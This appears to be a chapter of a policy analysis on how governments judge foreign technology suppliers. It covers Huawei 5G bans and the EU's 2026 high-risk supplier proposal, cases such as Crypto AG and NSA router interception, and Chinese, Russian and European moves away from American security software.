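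Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defined the network core by function. If software that handles subscribers' identities or routes their traffic moves to a local site, that site becomes part of the core, and the operator must buy the software from a supplier other than Huawei. The two agencies agreed on most of the engineering but disagreed about whether operators could enforce this boundary for a decade or more while suppliers kept updating everything on both sides of it.

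The British approach deals better with surveillance than with sabotage. Keeping Huawei out of the core limits what it can see, but does not stop it from disabling the thousands of base stations it supplies, which could be the more serious harm in a crisis. The NCSC's answer was to cap Huawei's share so that losing its equipment would not bring down the whole network.

### Australia and Britain

Australia decided first, on 23 August 2018. The government told operators that they might fail in their legal duty to protect their networks if they used suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". It named no company, but Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE understood that they were excluded. The government said it had found no combination of technical controls that reduced the risk enough, but did not accuse Huawei of misconduct. Deciding early kept costs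 down because operators had barely begun to build 5G. However, TPG, which had planned its new mobile network around Huawei, abandoned the project.

On 28 January 2020 Britain instead allowed Huawei a limited role. It labelled the company a high-risk vendor, barred it from the network core and from sensitive places such as nuclear sites, and limited it to 35 percent of the radio network. British officials knew Huawei's products unusually well because an evaluation centre had inspected them since 2010. They thought excluding the company would also carry risks, because only two large suppliers would remain, Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden.

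The compromise lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make Huawei-designed chips. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for the security of Huawei's products, because the company would have to rebuild them with unfamiliar parts. On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove their existing Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, said the January and July restrictions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

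Britain also had political reasons to exclude Huawei. Thirty-eight Conservative MPs had rebelled over the company in March, the Trump administration had threatened to reconsider intelligence sharing, and China had just imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. But the official reason was a serious one. Neither Chinese law nor the equipment's capabilities had changed, but the United States had cut Huawei off from its own suppliers, which made it unreliable for everyone who depended on it. The United States could therefore force an ally to exclude Huawei without proving anything about espionage.

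### The United States and the bill for replacement

The United States acted against Huawei in stages, much as it did against Kaspersky. A House committee warned against the company in 2012. The defence authorisation act for 2019 barred federal agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with firms that relied on it. In 2020 the FCC stopped operators from spending federal subsidies on Huawei or ZTE, and in November 2022 it stopped approving either company's new equipment for sale.

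Large American operators had mostly avoided Huawei, but small rural ones had bought its equipment because it was cheap. Congress promised to pay them to "rip and replace" it and voted $1.9 billion for the purpose. In July 2022 the FCC put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion and announced that it could pay only about 39.5 percent of each claim. Operators were then legally required to remove equipment that they could not afford to replace, and some warned that they might have to switch off service. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion only in December 2024. Poorer countries have reason to doubt that anyone will pay for them to replace Huawei equipment, given that the United States took nearly five years to fully fund its removal from its smallest networks.

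Removing Huawei equipment did not keep Chinese intelligence out of American networks. In late 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies and in some cases reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The hackers got in largely through flaws in non-Chinese equipment, so, as in the SolarWinds case, they did not need a supplier from their own country.

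### Europe's voluntary toolbox

EU member states agreed on a common set of measures, the 5G security toolbox, in January 2020. It advised them to assess each supplier's risk, including the chance of interference by its home state, and to exclude high-risk suppliers from the key parts of networks where necessary. The toolbox was not binding, and many governments did not follow it. In June 2023 the European Commission reported that ten of the 27 member states had used legal powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers, and said that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks" than other suppliers.

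Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE in October 2020, although the head of Ericsson, the Swedish firm with the most to gain, opposed the ban for fear of Chinese retaliation. France never announced a ban, but the licences it granted for Huawei equipment would expire after a few years. Germany hesitated until July 2024, when operators agreed to remove Chinese components from their core networks by the end of 2026 and to replace the Chinese software that manages their radio networks by the end of 2029, while leaving the antennas in place. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has since ruled out Chinese components in German 6G networks, according to heise online's *Digital Sovereignty*. Spain kept Huawei, as did Hungary, which hosts a large Huawei logistics centre.

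### The Commission's 2026 proposal

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed revising the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act to replace the voluntary approach with binding law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had told the European Parliament that high-risk suppliers were still present in critical parts of Europe's 5G infrastructure (Armangau, *Brussels pushes for stronger cybersecurity oversight of high-risk technology suppliers*, Euronews).

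According to *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the process in the original text would begin with an assessment of "non-technical risk", the likelihood that a foreign state could use its influence over a supplier to disrupt a service, compromise a product or extract data. The Commission or a group of at least three member states could request the assessment, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). The assessment would identify "key ICT assets", the components whose failure or manipulation could seriously harm a sector.

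The Commission could then designate a country as a cybersecurity concern. According to the Estonian law firm COBALT, the grounds include laws that oblige companies to report software flaws to the government, a lack of effective oversight, and substantiated signs of malicious cyber activity from the country. China would meet the first, since a 2021 regulation gives companies 48 hours to report flaws in their products to a ministry. Every supplier established in a designated country, or controlled from one, would automatically count as high-risk. According to the consultancy Cullen International, having executive management in the country would be enough to establish control, so a supplier would gain little by moving its legal headquarters abroad. The Commission could also designate individual companies.

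A high-risk supplier would lose access to EU certification, standard-setting and related public contracts and funds. The Commission could ban organisations in critical sectors from using the supplier's components in key assets, or impose lesser measures such as audits, staff vetting and limits on sending data abroad. Suppliers would have a right to be heard before a decision. They could also ask for an exemption by showing that safeguards worked, and the Commission could limit its duration and require regular audits.

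The rules would cover 18 sectors. Eleven are "high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, managed IT services, public administration and space. The others are postal services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers and research. Organisations could be fined up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover for some disclosure failures, 2 percent for other breaches and 7 percent for the most serious, such as using forbidden components.

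Telecoms operators would face the strictest rules. The draft already lists their key assets, and mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove components from high-risk suppliers once the list of those suppliers is published. The Commission would set the deadlines for fixed and satellite networks later. According to its impact assessment, about 32 percent of 5G radio equipment in the EU comes from suppliers that a designation could affect.

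Operators quickly objected to the cost of the proposal. Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), from the Chinese state press, highlighted a statement by 17 European telecoms chief executives that the proposal could drain the money for 5G and 6G. A paper on the website of BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators, objected that operators would have to scrap equipment they had not finished paying off. SpaceWar reported that China's foreign ministry called the plan protectionism and threatened "necessary measures".

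Member states also asked whether the EU had the power to do this. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records that several governments wanted the Council's lawyers to examine the legal basis, the EU's power over the internal market. National security remains a matter for each state. Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026) cites a non-binding opinion supporting that view, written by an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by the Estonian operator Elisa.

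By late November 2026 the member states had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, reports that the focus is now on individual companies. A draft report from the Parliament's industry committee had already suggested the same shift, according to pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). The Parliament has been tougher on timing. El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reported in September that it was cutting the removal period to two years, while Spain had wanted four. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so the proposal is not yet law, and Hogan Lovells expected adoption in 2027 at the earliest.

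Huawei could still end up on the list. But the change weakens the reasoning behind the proposal, which heise online summed up as asking who built a device and which laws bind its maker, whether or not it contains a backdoor. Every Chinese company has a duty to help Chinese intelligence, so if the Commission must make its case firm by firm, it will either repeat the argument about Chinese law for each company or look for evidence of misconduct, which is very hard to find. Clubic's *L'UE renonce à désigner la Chine comme menace cyber* also cites a likely reason for the retreat: Europe's dependence on Chinese equipment in telecoms, energy and transport, which the law was meant to solve.

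### States that kept Huawei

Most governments outside the American alliance system never restricted Huawei, and some close partners of Washington did not either.

In the Gulf, operators in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain all built 5G with Huawei equipment. Bahrain did so while hosting the US Navy's Fifth Fleet. The United States pressed the UAE over Huawei during talks on selling it F-35 fighter jets, and in December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements and restrictions on its sovereignty. It would not give up a working phone network for aircraft it could do without. However, the Emirati AI company G42 gave up Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips and AI. It said in 2023 that it was removing the hardware, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later.

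Huawei's position is stronger still in Africa, where by common estimates it built around 70 percent of 4G networks, often with loans from Chinese state banks. When American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of parts in 2019, South Africa's four main operators asked President Cyril Ramaphosa to intervene, and he publicly took Huawei's side. To the South African government, the United States looked like the country most likely to disrupt its networks.

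Some African governments may also have worried less about Huawei's privileged access because it could help them monitor their own citizens. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it.

South-East Asian states have mostly avoided taking an open position on Huawei. Mahathir Mohamad, then Malaysia's prime minister, said in 2019 that there might be some spying but there was little in Malaysia to spy on. But Malaysia gave its first 5G network to Ericsson in 2021, and Huawei and ZTE supplied equipment for the second, built by the operator U Mobile. Thailand and the Philippines, both treaty allies of the United States, let operators buy from Huawei. Vietnam avoided Chinese equipment for years without announcing a ban. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Vietnamese state-owned operators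 had begun awarding 5G contracts to Huawei and ZTE, the first of them weeks after Washington announced heavy tariffs on Vietnamese goods.

### The African Union headquarters

The African Union (AU) case best shows how a recipient behaves after an alleged breach. China paid for and built the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in January 2012, and Huawei supplied much of its computing and network equipment.

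In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that for five years the AU building's servers had copied their contents to servers in Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. Unnamed AU sources told the newspaper that a technician had noticed in January 2017 that network traffic peaked when the offices were empty. The AU then bought its own servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them. A search reportedly found microphones in desks and walls.

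China's ambassador to the AU called the report preposterous, and Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the AU Commission, said during a visit to Beijing that the allegations were false. The AU published no technical findings. Huawei said that any leak had not come through technology it supplied. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute pointed out that Huawei had provided the data centre involved, which shows that the company had access, but not that it used that access.

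On 31 May 2019 the African Union (AU) signed a new agreement with Huawei to work together on broadband, cloud computing, 5G and AI. In December 2020 Reuters reported on an internal AU memo about a second intrusion. After a warning from Japanese researchers, AU staff had found hackers copying footage from security cameras across the site. The researchers linked the group to China, which denied involvement, and no public evidence tied Huawei to the intrusion.

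The public evidence does not show who copied the AU's files, or even that the official denials were untrue. But *Le Monde* reported that the AU replaced its servers and refused Chinese help with the new ones, which is hard to explain if the alarm was false. If the report was right, the AU chose to fix the leak quietly. China had paid for the building and was a major lender to many member states, so an open accusation would have done the AU more harm than the theft of the documents. Paul Kagame, who was about to take over as the AU's chair, said that spying was not unique to China and that he wished Africans had built the headquarters themselves.

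### Price, finance, alliance and threat

Price clearly matters, but most of the figures come from interested parties. The GSMA, the operators' trade body, estimated in 2019 that excluding Chinese suppliers would add €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe. A Huawei-funded study by Oxford Economics estimated the increase at between 8 and 29 percent across several countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that up to $75 billion in state support had helped Huawei undercut rivals by around 30 percent, which Huawei disputed.

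Financing often matters more than the list price, because an operator in a poor country may not be able to borrow elsewhere on similar terms. In 2021 the United States offered a development loan of up to $500 million to a group led by Kenya's Safaricom that was seeking a licence in Ethiopia, on condition that none of the money was spent on Huawei or ZTE equipment. The group won the licence. One case proves little, but it suggests that some operators choose Huawei because of the financing available.

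Roxana Radu and Cedric Amon, in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, point to path dependency, the way earlier purchases constrain later ones. The constraint is partly technical. Most early 5G networks ran on top of an existing 4G network, and equipment from different makers worked together poorly, so an operator with Huawei 4G had a strong reason to buy Huawei 5G. Past purchases do not explain everything, though, since Britain and Germany both had a great deal of Huawei equipment but restricted it four years apart.

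Political scientists have paid more attention to alliances. In *The US Way or Huawei?* (2024), Øystein Soknes Christie, Jo Jakobsen and Tor Georg Jakobsen treat the decision as a sign of where smaller states place themselves between the United States and China. That fits Australia, Britain and Japan. But American allies did not all respond alike, as Ji-Young Lee, Eugeniu Han and Keren Zhu discuss for Asia in *Decoupling from China* (2022). The table suggests that a treaty with Washington is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether a state excluded Huawei.

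| State | Tie to the United States | Relations with China at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Treaty ally | Quarrel over political interference | Ban in 2018 |
| Japan | Treaty ally | Territorial dispute | Effective exclusion from 2018 |
| India | Partner, no alliance | Deadly border clash in 2020 | No place in the 5G trials of 2021 |
| Vietnam | Partner, no alliance | Territorial dispute | Avoidance until 2025 |
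| South Korea | Treaty ally | Heavy trade dependence | Left to operators; one used Huawei |
| Philippines | Treaty ally | Territorial dispute, but a president courting Beijing | Kept Huawei |
| Hungary | NATO member | Warm, with Chinese investment | Kept Huawei |
| UAE | Hosts American forces | Close trade ties | Kept Huawei |

Perceived threat from China fits these cases better than alliance with the United States does. India has no alliance with the United States and a strong interest in cheap equipment, yet it left Huawei out of its 5G trials within a year of losing twenty soldiers in a border clash with China. Hungary belongs to NATO but does not regard China as a danger, and it kept Huawei. The Philippine case shows that the decision depends on how the government of the day sees the threat. This interpretation rests on a few well-known cases, and threat and alliance are hard to separate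 because states often ally with the United States out of fear of China.

Karsten Friis and Olav Lysne argued in *Development and Change* in 2021 that no technical test can establish that equipment this complex is safe, so governments have to decide on the basis of political trust. Consistent with this argument, governments with similar engineering advice reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about China. Price, loans and installed equipment mattered most to governments that saw no serious threat, and slowed action by those that did.

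### From network equipment to security tools

States are most likely to accept a suspected supplier when they do not expect a conflict with its home state, already depend on its products and have nobody offering to pay for an alternative. A rival power seems able to change their decision when it ties its demands to something they badly want, as with G42.

Some of this should carry over to security software. Kaspersky still does good business in the Gulf and African markets that kept Huawei, so countries that tolerate one suspected supplier seem to tolerate another. States could also copy the British idea of keeping a supplier away from the most sensitive places. Brazil did something similar in its 2021 spectrum auction, which let Huawei supply commercial 5G but required a separate, more tightly controlled network for the federal government. A ministry could likewise refuse a foreign security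 product that the country's shops and schools still use.

The comparison with security software fails on cost, because much of the tolerance for Huawei came from equipment already installed, and a security agent is far cheaper to remove. A state that keeps Huawei because it can't afford to replace it might well refuse a foreign security tool. Security tools also have access to more data. Base stations carry a great deal of traffic that apps have already encrypted, while an agent on a computer reads files and messages before encryption. In this respect the African Union's servers are a closer parallel than any 5G network, and after the alleged data theft the African Union took control of its servers while continuing to buy from Huawei.

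Alternative suppliers also matter. Every government that excluded Huawei could turn to Ericsson or Nokia, whose home states few people fear. Even so, Britain worried in January 2020 about relying on only two suppliers, and Germany took years to act. Where the best protection comes only from the firms of one or two powers, a state that distrusts them has to accept weaker protection, which is a greater sacrifice than Huawei's critics had to ask of anyone.

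## Distrust of American and Israeli security products

Most of the largest security companies are American, and several others are Israeli. From the Chinese or Russian point of view, American firms meet all three grounds on which the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky: a rival government has legal power over them, their products collect sensitive data, and they can change or withhold their software at any time. Both countries have ordered organisations to stop using such products. European governments worry less about American spying or sabotage than about the US government cutting off a service they depend on.

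### What American law can compel

The closest American counterpart to the Russian and Chinese statutes is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and keep that help secret. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the general procedures about once a year, but no judge approves the individual targets. The government reported about 292,000 targets for 2024.

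Security companies don't carry other people's messages, so for years it was doubtful whether Section 702 covered them. In April 2024 Congress extended the law to any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. A company whose agent runs on a foreign ministry's mail server seems to be covered. The Justice Department said it would apply the new wording only to the type of company that had prompted the change, reportedly a data centre. But a later administration could drop that policy, just as the Commerce Department said Kaspersky's leaders could drop the company's rules on staff access.

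The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to give criminal investigators data in their "possession, custody, or control" even when they store it abroad. An American security vendor that keeps customers' telemetry in its own cloud is probably covered. Investigators need a judge's warrant to get the contents of communications, and the provider can object on narrow grounds if foreign law forbids disclosure. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

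The US government can also order American companies to stop serving foreign customers. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare an emergency and forbid Americans to deal with a named person or country. In October 2019 Adobe told its customers in Venezuela that it would close their accounts because of such an order. It kept serving them only after the US government granted it a licence.

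It is less clear whether a court could make a company send its customers a doctored update. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple publicly refused, and a judge in New York rejected a similar request in another case. The FBI then found another way into the gunman's phone and dropped the matter, so no higher court ruled on it.

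### What courts and disclosure add

Apple defied the US government and went on selling phones. In Russia, the messaging service Telegram challenged an FSB demand for its encryption keys in the Supreme Court in 2018. It lost, and the authorities began blocking the service within weeks. American companies can also lobby against surveillance laws and publish rough counts of the secret orders they receive. They can therefore resist their government far more easily than Kaspersky or Huawei can.

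A company may challenge a surveillance order and lose without its customers knowing. Yahoo challenged foreign-intelligence orders in 2007 and 2008, and the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. Yahoo lost in the secret surveillance court and again on appeal. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company until 2013, and did not see most of the documents until 2014.

American safeguards mainly protect Americans. The US Supreme Court has held that the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches does not generally cover foreigners abroad. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because Section 702 did not limit surveillance enough and Europeans could not challenge it in court. The court's objections resemble those the European Court of Human Rights raised about Russian law in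 *Roman Zakharov*. A replacement agreement, which gives Europeans a special review court, survived its first legal challenge in September 2025. But the review court rests on an executive order, which a president can revoke. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that oversees these surveillance programmes, leaving it without a quorum.

Courts, Congress and the press would make it risky for the US government to use an American product for crude political ends, which can give allies some comfort. They give rivals almost none, because spying on a target like the Chinese foreign ministry is an ordinary purpose of American intelligence law, and a court that worked perfectly would approve it.

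### Crypto AG

The best-documented abuse of a trusted supplier involved Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies paid about $5.75 million and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The journalists drew on an internal CIA history and a German one, and neither agency disputed the documents' authenticity.

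The NSA helped design the machines. A cipher machine scrambles a message by combining it with a stream of characters that should look random to anyone without the key. The rigged models produced a stream that looked random but repeated often enough for NSA computers to work out the pattern. Crypto AG sold secure versions to a few friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. During the 1980s, its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. Iran, India, Pakistan and Argentina bought the machines, but the Soviet Union and China never did.

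Some customers became suspicious. Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, until the company paid a million dollars. He did not know who owned the company. When he spoke publicly about his suspicions, several governments suspended or cancelled contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until the company's assets were sold in 2018.

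Buyers had chosen a Swiss supplier because Switzerland was neutral. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies controlled the company. A rule based on the supplier's nationality would have failed, because neither the buyers nor most of the staff knew who controlled the company.

### Intercepted routers and altered filters

In the Cisco case, the NSA bypassed the supplier. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from June 2010, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had given him. In it, an NSA manager explained that staff intercepted network devices on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location and installed "beacon implants", hidden components that later contact the NSA and give it access. Staff then repackaged the devices and sent them on. Photographs showed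 staff opening a Cisco box.

The newsletter described a delivery to Syria's state telecoms company. After several months, one implant made contact, and the NSA discovered that the country's mobile network ran over the same equipment, which gave the agency more access than it had expected.

No published evidence shows that Cisco knew about the interception, but the effect on the Syrian operator was the same either way. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama, and the company later began shipping some equipment to unrelated addresses to make interception harder.

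A less certain case comes closer to what officials feared from Kaspersky, that a government would make a company use its protective software to search users' data. In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had searched all its users' incoming mail on behalf of American intelligence the previous year. The *New York Times* then reported, citing unnamed officials, that a secret court order had made Yahoo adapt its filter for spam and child abuse images to look for a digital signature linked to a terrorist group, and had forbidden the company to tell anyone. Yahoo called the Reuters report misleading.

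Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA paid the American security firm RSA $10 million to make a weakened random number generator the default in its encryption software. RSA denied knowingly building in a backdoor. In 2015 *The Intercept* published Snowden documents showing that the NSA and its British counterpart had studied Kaspersky's software for weaknesses and read email sent to the company about new malware. An accompanying list of other antivirus targets did not include the large American and British vendors.

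The strongest evidence about Israel comes from outside the security industry. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought exploded across Lebanon, and its walkie-talkies exploded a day later. The explosions killed dozens of people and wounded thousands. Several newspapers reported that Israeli intelligence had made the pagers and sold them through front companies, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later acknowledged approving the operation. It showed that Israel would pose as a supplier to sabotage an enemy. It is not direct evidence about commercial security firms, although founders of Check Point, the best-known Israeli firm, and the American firm Palo Alto Networks served in Israel's signals intelligence unit.

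The record of American misuse is much stronger than the public case against Kaspersky. The CIA's own history covers Crypto AG, and an NSA document with photographs covers the routers, while the most damaging claims about Kaspersky rest on anonymous officials. This difference exists partly because American secrets leak to a press that can print them, while nobody has published comparable FSB files, so it does not show that Russia abuses suppliers less often. Nobody has published proof that a current American antivirus or firewall company spied on its customers at Washington's request. But rival states have evidence that American intelligence was willing to spy through commercial products, whereas the Commerce Department had to infer Russia's willingness.

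### China's order of January 2026

China was removing foreign security software as early as 2014, when its central procurement office dropped Kaspersky and the American firm Symantec from its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese ones.

In mid-January 2026, three people briefed on the matter told Reuters that the authorities had instructed Chinese companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. The directive, seen by Bloomberg News and described in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026), required organisations to check whether they used any of the listed firms' products and replace them with domestic ones by the end of June. The stated reasons were that the products could send sensitive data abroad or create other weaknesses, and the directive also accused the firms, without evidence, of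 ties to intelligence agencies. In a notice dated 19 December 2025, a securities regulator had already said that Palo Alto's products had unspecified "security issues".

The two news agencies named the same sixteen companies. The companies' products differ greatly in what they can access, and several of the companies do no business in China.

| Company | What its products reach | Position in China, January 2026 |
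|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point | Network traffic, which their firewalls can decrypt if the customer allows it | Offices or support addresses there |
| VMware (owned by Broadcom) | Whole servers, which run inside its software | Broadcom has six locations |
| CrowdStrike, SentinelOne | Every program on a protected machine | Say they do not sell there |
| CyberArk | Administrators' passwords | No comment reported |
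| Wiz, Orca Security | A customer's cloud accounts | Orca says nobody notified it |
| Claroty | Industrial control networks | Says it does not sell there |
| Mandiant, Recorded Future | Breach investigations and threat reports | Recorded Future does no business there |
| Rapid7, Imperva, Cato Networks | Lists of software flaws, web applications, office networks | No comment reported |
| McAfee | Home computers | Says its products are not for governments or businesses |

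The list looks more like a selection of prominent firms, some of which had publicly accused China of hacking, than a record of what Chinese companies had installed. Such a record would probably have left out CrowdStrike and Recorded Future, although foreign subsidiaries or unofficial copies could explain a few of the entries.

According to The Jakarta Post's *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (2026), Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the instruction, and the two regulators it asked did not reply. At least one firm on the Chinese list, Orca, learned of the directive from reporters, whereas Kaspersky was able to contest the Commerce Department's ban before the department published its decision.

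Chinese buyers have many domestic alternatives. The country has more than 5,000 security companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China’s Reported Software Ban*, and Security Affairs' *Palo Alto Networks Faces China Cybersecurity Review Amid Rising Tech Tensions* notes that Huawei and H3C market their firewalls as replacements for foreign ones. The order therefore served Beijing's commercial interests as well as its security interests.

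No public figures show how many organisations met the June deadline. On 6 August, five weeks after it passed, the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a formal security review of Palo Alto products sold in the country, which suggests that the January order had not removed them from the market. The review is based on the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on cybersecurity reviews, according to China Daily's *US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China* (2026). Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026) mentions no specific flaw. In 2023, after a similar review of the American memory-chip maker Micron, the regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products, according to Asianet Newsable's *PANW Stock Holds Near Record Highs Despite Fresh China Security Review*.

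The order may also have changed what Palo Alto tells customers elsewhere. In February the company published a report on a worldwide spying campaign. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a draft had linked the hackers to Beijing, but that the company toned this down because it feared retaliation against itself or its clients (Insurance Journal, 2026). If so, a security company can come under pressure from any state where it has customers or staff, not just its home state.

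### Russia's decree on "unfriendly" states

Western security companies began leaving Russia within days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Cisco and Fortinet stopped doing business there, and organisations that relied on them lost support and updates. President Putin responded to these withdrawals on 1 May by signing Decree 250, which bars the use of information-protection tools from "unfriendly" states as of 1 January 2025.

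The ban covers government bodies, state corporations, strategic companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin bans Russian state bodies from using data protection software* (2022) reproduces the list of "unfriendly" countries, which includes the United States, Britain, the EU states, Japan and Switzerland, but not Israel. Russia's ban, unlike China's, therefore did not cover purely Israeli products. In June 2024 Putin extended the ban to cybersecurity services, according to TASS's *Putin bans use of cybersecurity services from unfriendly countries since 2025*, after the US Treasury had announced its own restrictions on IT services to Russia. Decree 250 also requires the organisations it covers to give FSB officers access, including remote access, to monitor their internet-facing systems.

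The ban took effect on schedule, but compliance is hard to measure. Most of the figures come from Russian security vendors, which want to show both progress and unmet demand, and their surveys include private firms that the decree does not cover. UserGate, a Russian firewall maker, surveyed 335 managers in late 2025 and concluded that about 60 percent of the security tools in use were Russian, according to CNews' *UserGate* (2026). CNews reported in February 2026 that more than half of the companies still used some foreign security products, often obtained through unofficial imports or as pirated copies. Only 9 percent of the companies that admitted to these methods were ready to give them up, and none of the largest were.

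A later survey by another Russian vendor suggests a steady shift to Russian firewalls. In 2026, 55 percent of organisations used only Russian firewalls, up from 47 percent a year earlier, and 37 percent used a mixture of Russian and foreign ones, according to CNews' *«Код Безопасности»: 55% компаний России перешли на отечественные межсетевые экраны* (2026). For ordinary network equipment, the share of companies using only Russian products was just 3 percent in a survey reported by RB.RU's *Только 3% компаний перешли на отечественное оборудование*, and Russian replacements for American data-centre switches hardly exist.

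In November 2026 the Russian government set a new deadline of 1 September 2028 for critical infrastructure to move to domestic software of all kinds, with exceptions, according to ComNews' *Правительство РФ ввело новые правила для КИИ* (2026). Officials had proposed in May letting some companies wait until 2036. Smuggled firewalls without support contracts may not receive fixes for known flaws, so the departure of Western vendors and the ban have probably made some Russian networks less secure in the short term.

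### Europe and the prosecutor's email

The European dispute began with American sanctions. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued an arrest warrant for Netanyahu, and the Treasury sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss email provider.

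Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true if the official's account was closed while the court's service continued, but it remains unclear who closed the account and whether Microsoft insisted on it. An American sanctions order led to a senior official of an international court losing his email, though no one had accused Microsoft's software of a flaw. In October 2025 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German government.

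Several European public bodies were also replacing American software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to replace Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice, and by October 2025 had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's systems. Denmark's digital ministry announced a switch to LibreOffice in June 2025, while Trump was pressing his claim to Greenland, and the French city of Lyon announced a similar move that month. In January 2026 the French government said its staff would switch from American video-call services to a French one by 2027.

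Cost and a preference for open-source software were also reasons, and Schleswig-Holstein's plans predate the court's troubles. These bodies mostly replaced word processing, email and video-call software, which already had free or European substitutes. Far fewer have announced plans to drop American security products, although European ones exist.

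## Why inspection and local hosting have not settled the doubt

Most governments that excluded Kaspersky or Huawei had no public proof of misuse, so both companies could reply that officials should inspect their products before judging them. Huawei has let British inspectors read its code since 2010. Kaspersky opened its code to visitors and moved much of its data processing to Switzerland. Some American cloud companies now let European firms run their software, and the French government accepts one such arrangement for sensitive data. These measures reduce real risks, but none deals with every harm a supplier could do.

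### Britain's inspection centre for Huawei

Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Its engineers read the source code of products that British operators use, test the equipment in copies of the operators' networks and report the flaws they find. Huawei owns the centre and pays for it, but British intelligence vets its staff of about 40, according to Capacity Media's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*. Recruits need the same clearance as members of the intelligence services and work under escort until they get it.

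In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and the government set up an oversight board the next year. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the head of the NCSC chairs the board, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and officials and telecoms operators fill most of the other seats. If members disagree, GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs, has the final say. The NCSC alone decides which products the centre examines. Auditors from Ernst & Young check every year that Huawei's headquarters does not interfere, and they have found only minor lapses, such as test equipment that arrived late.

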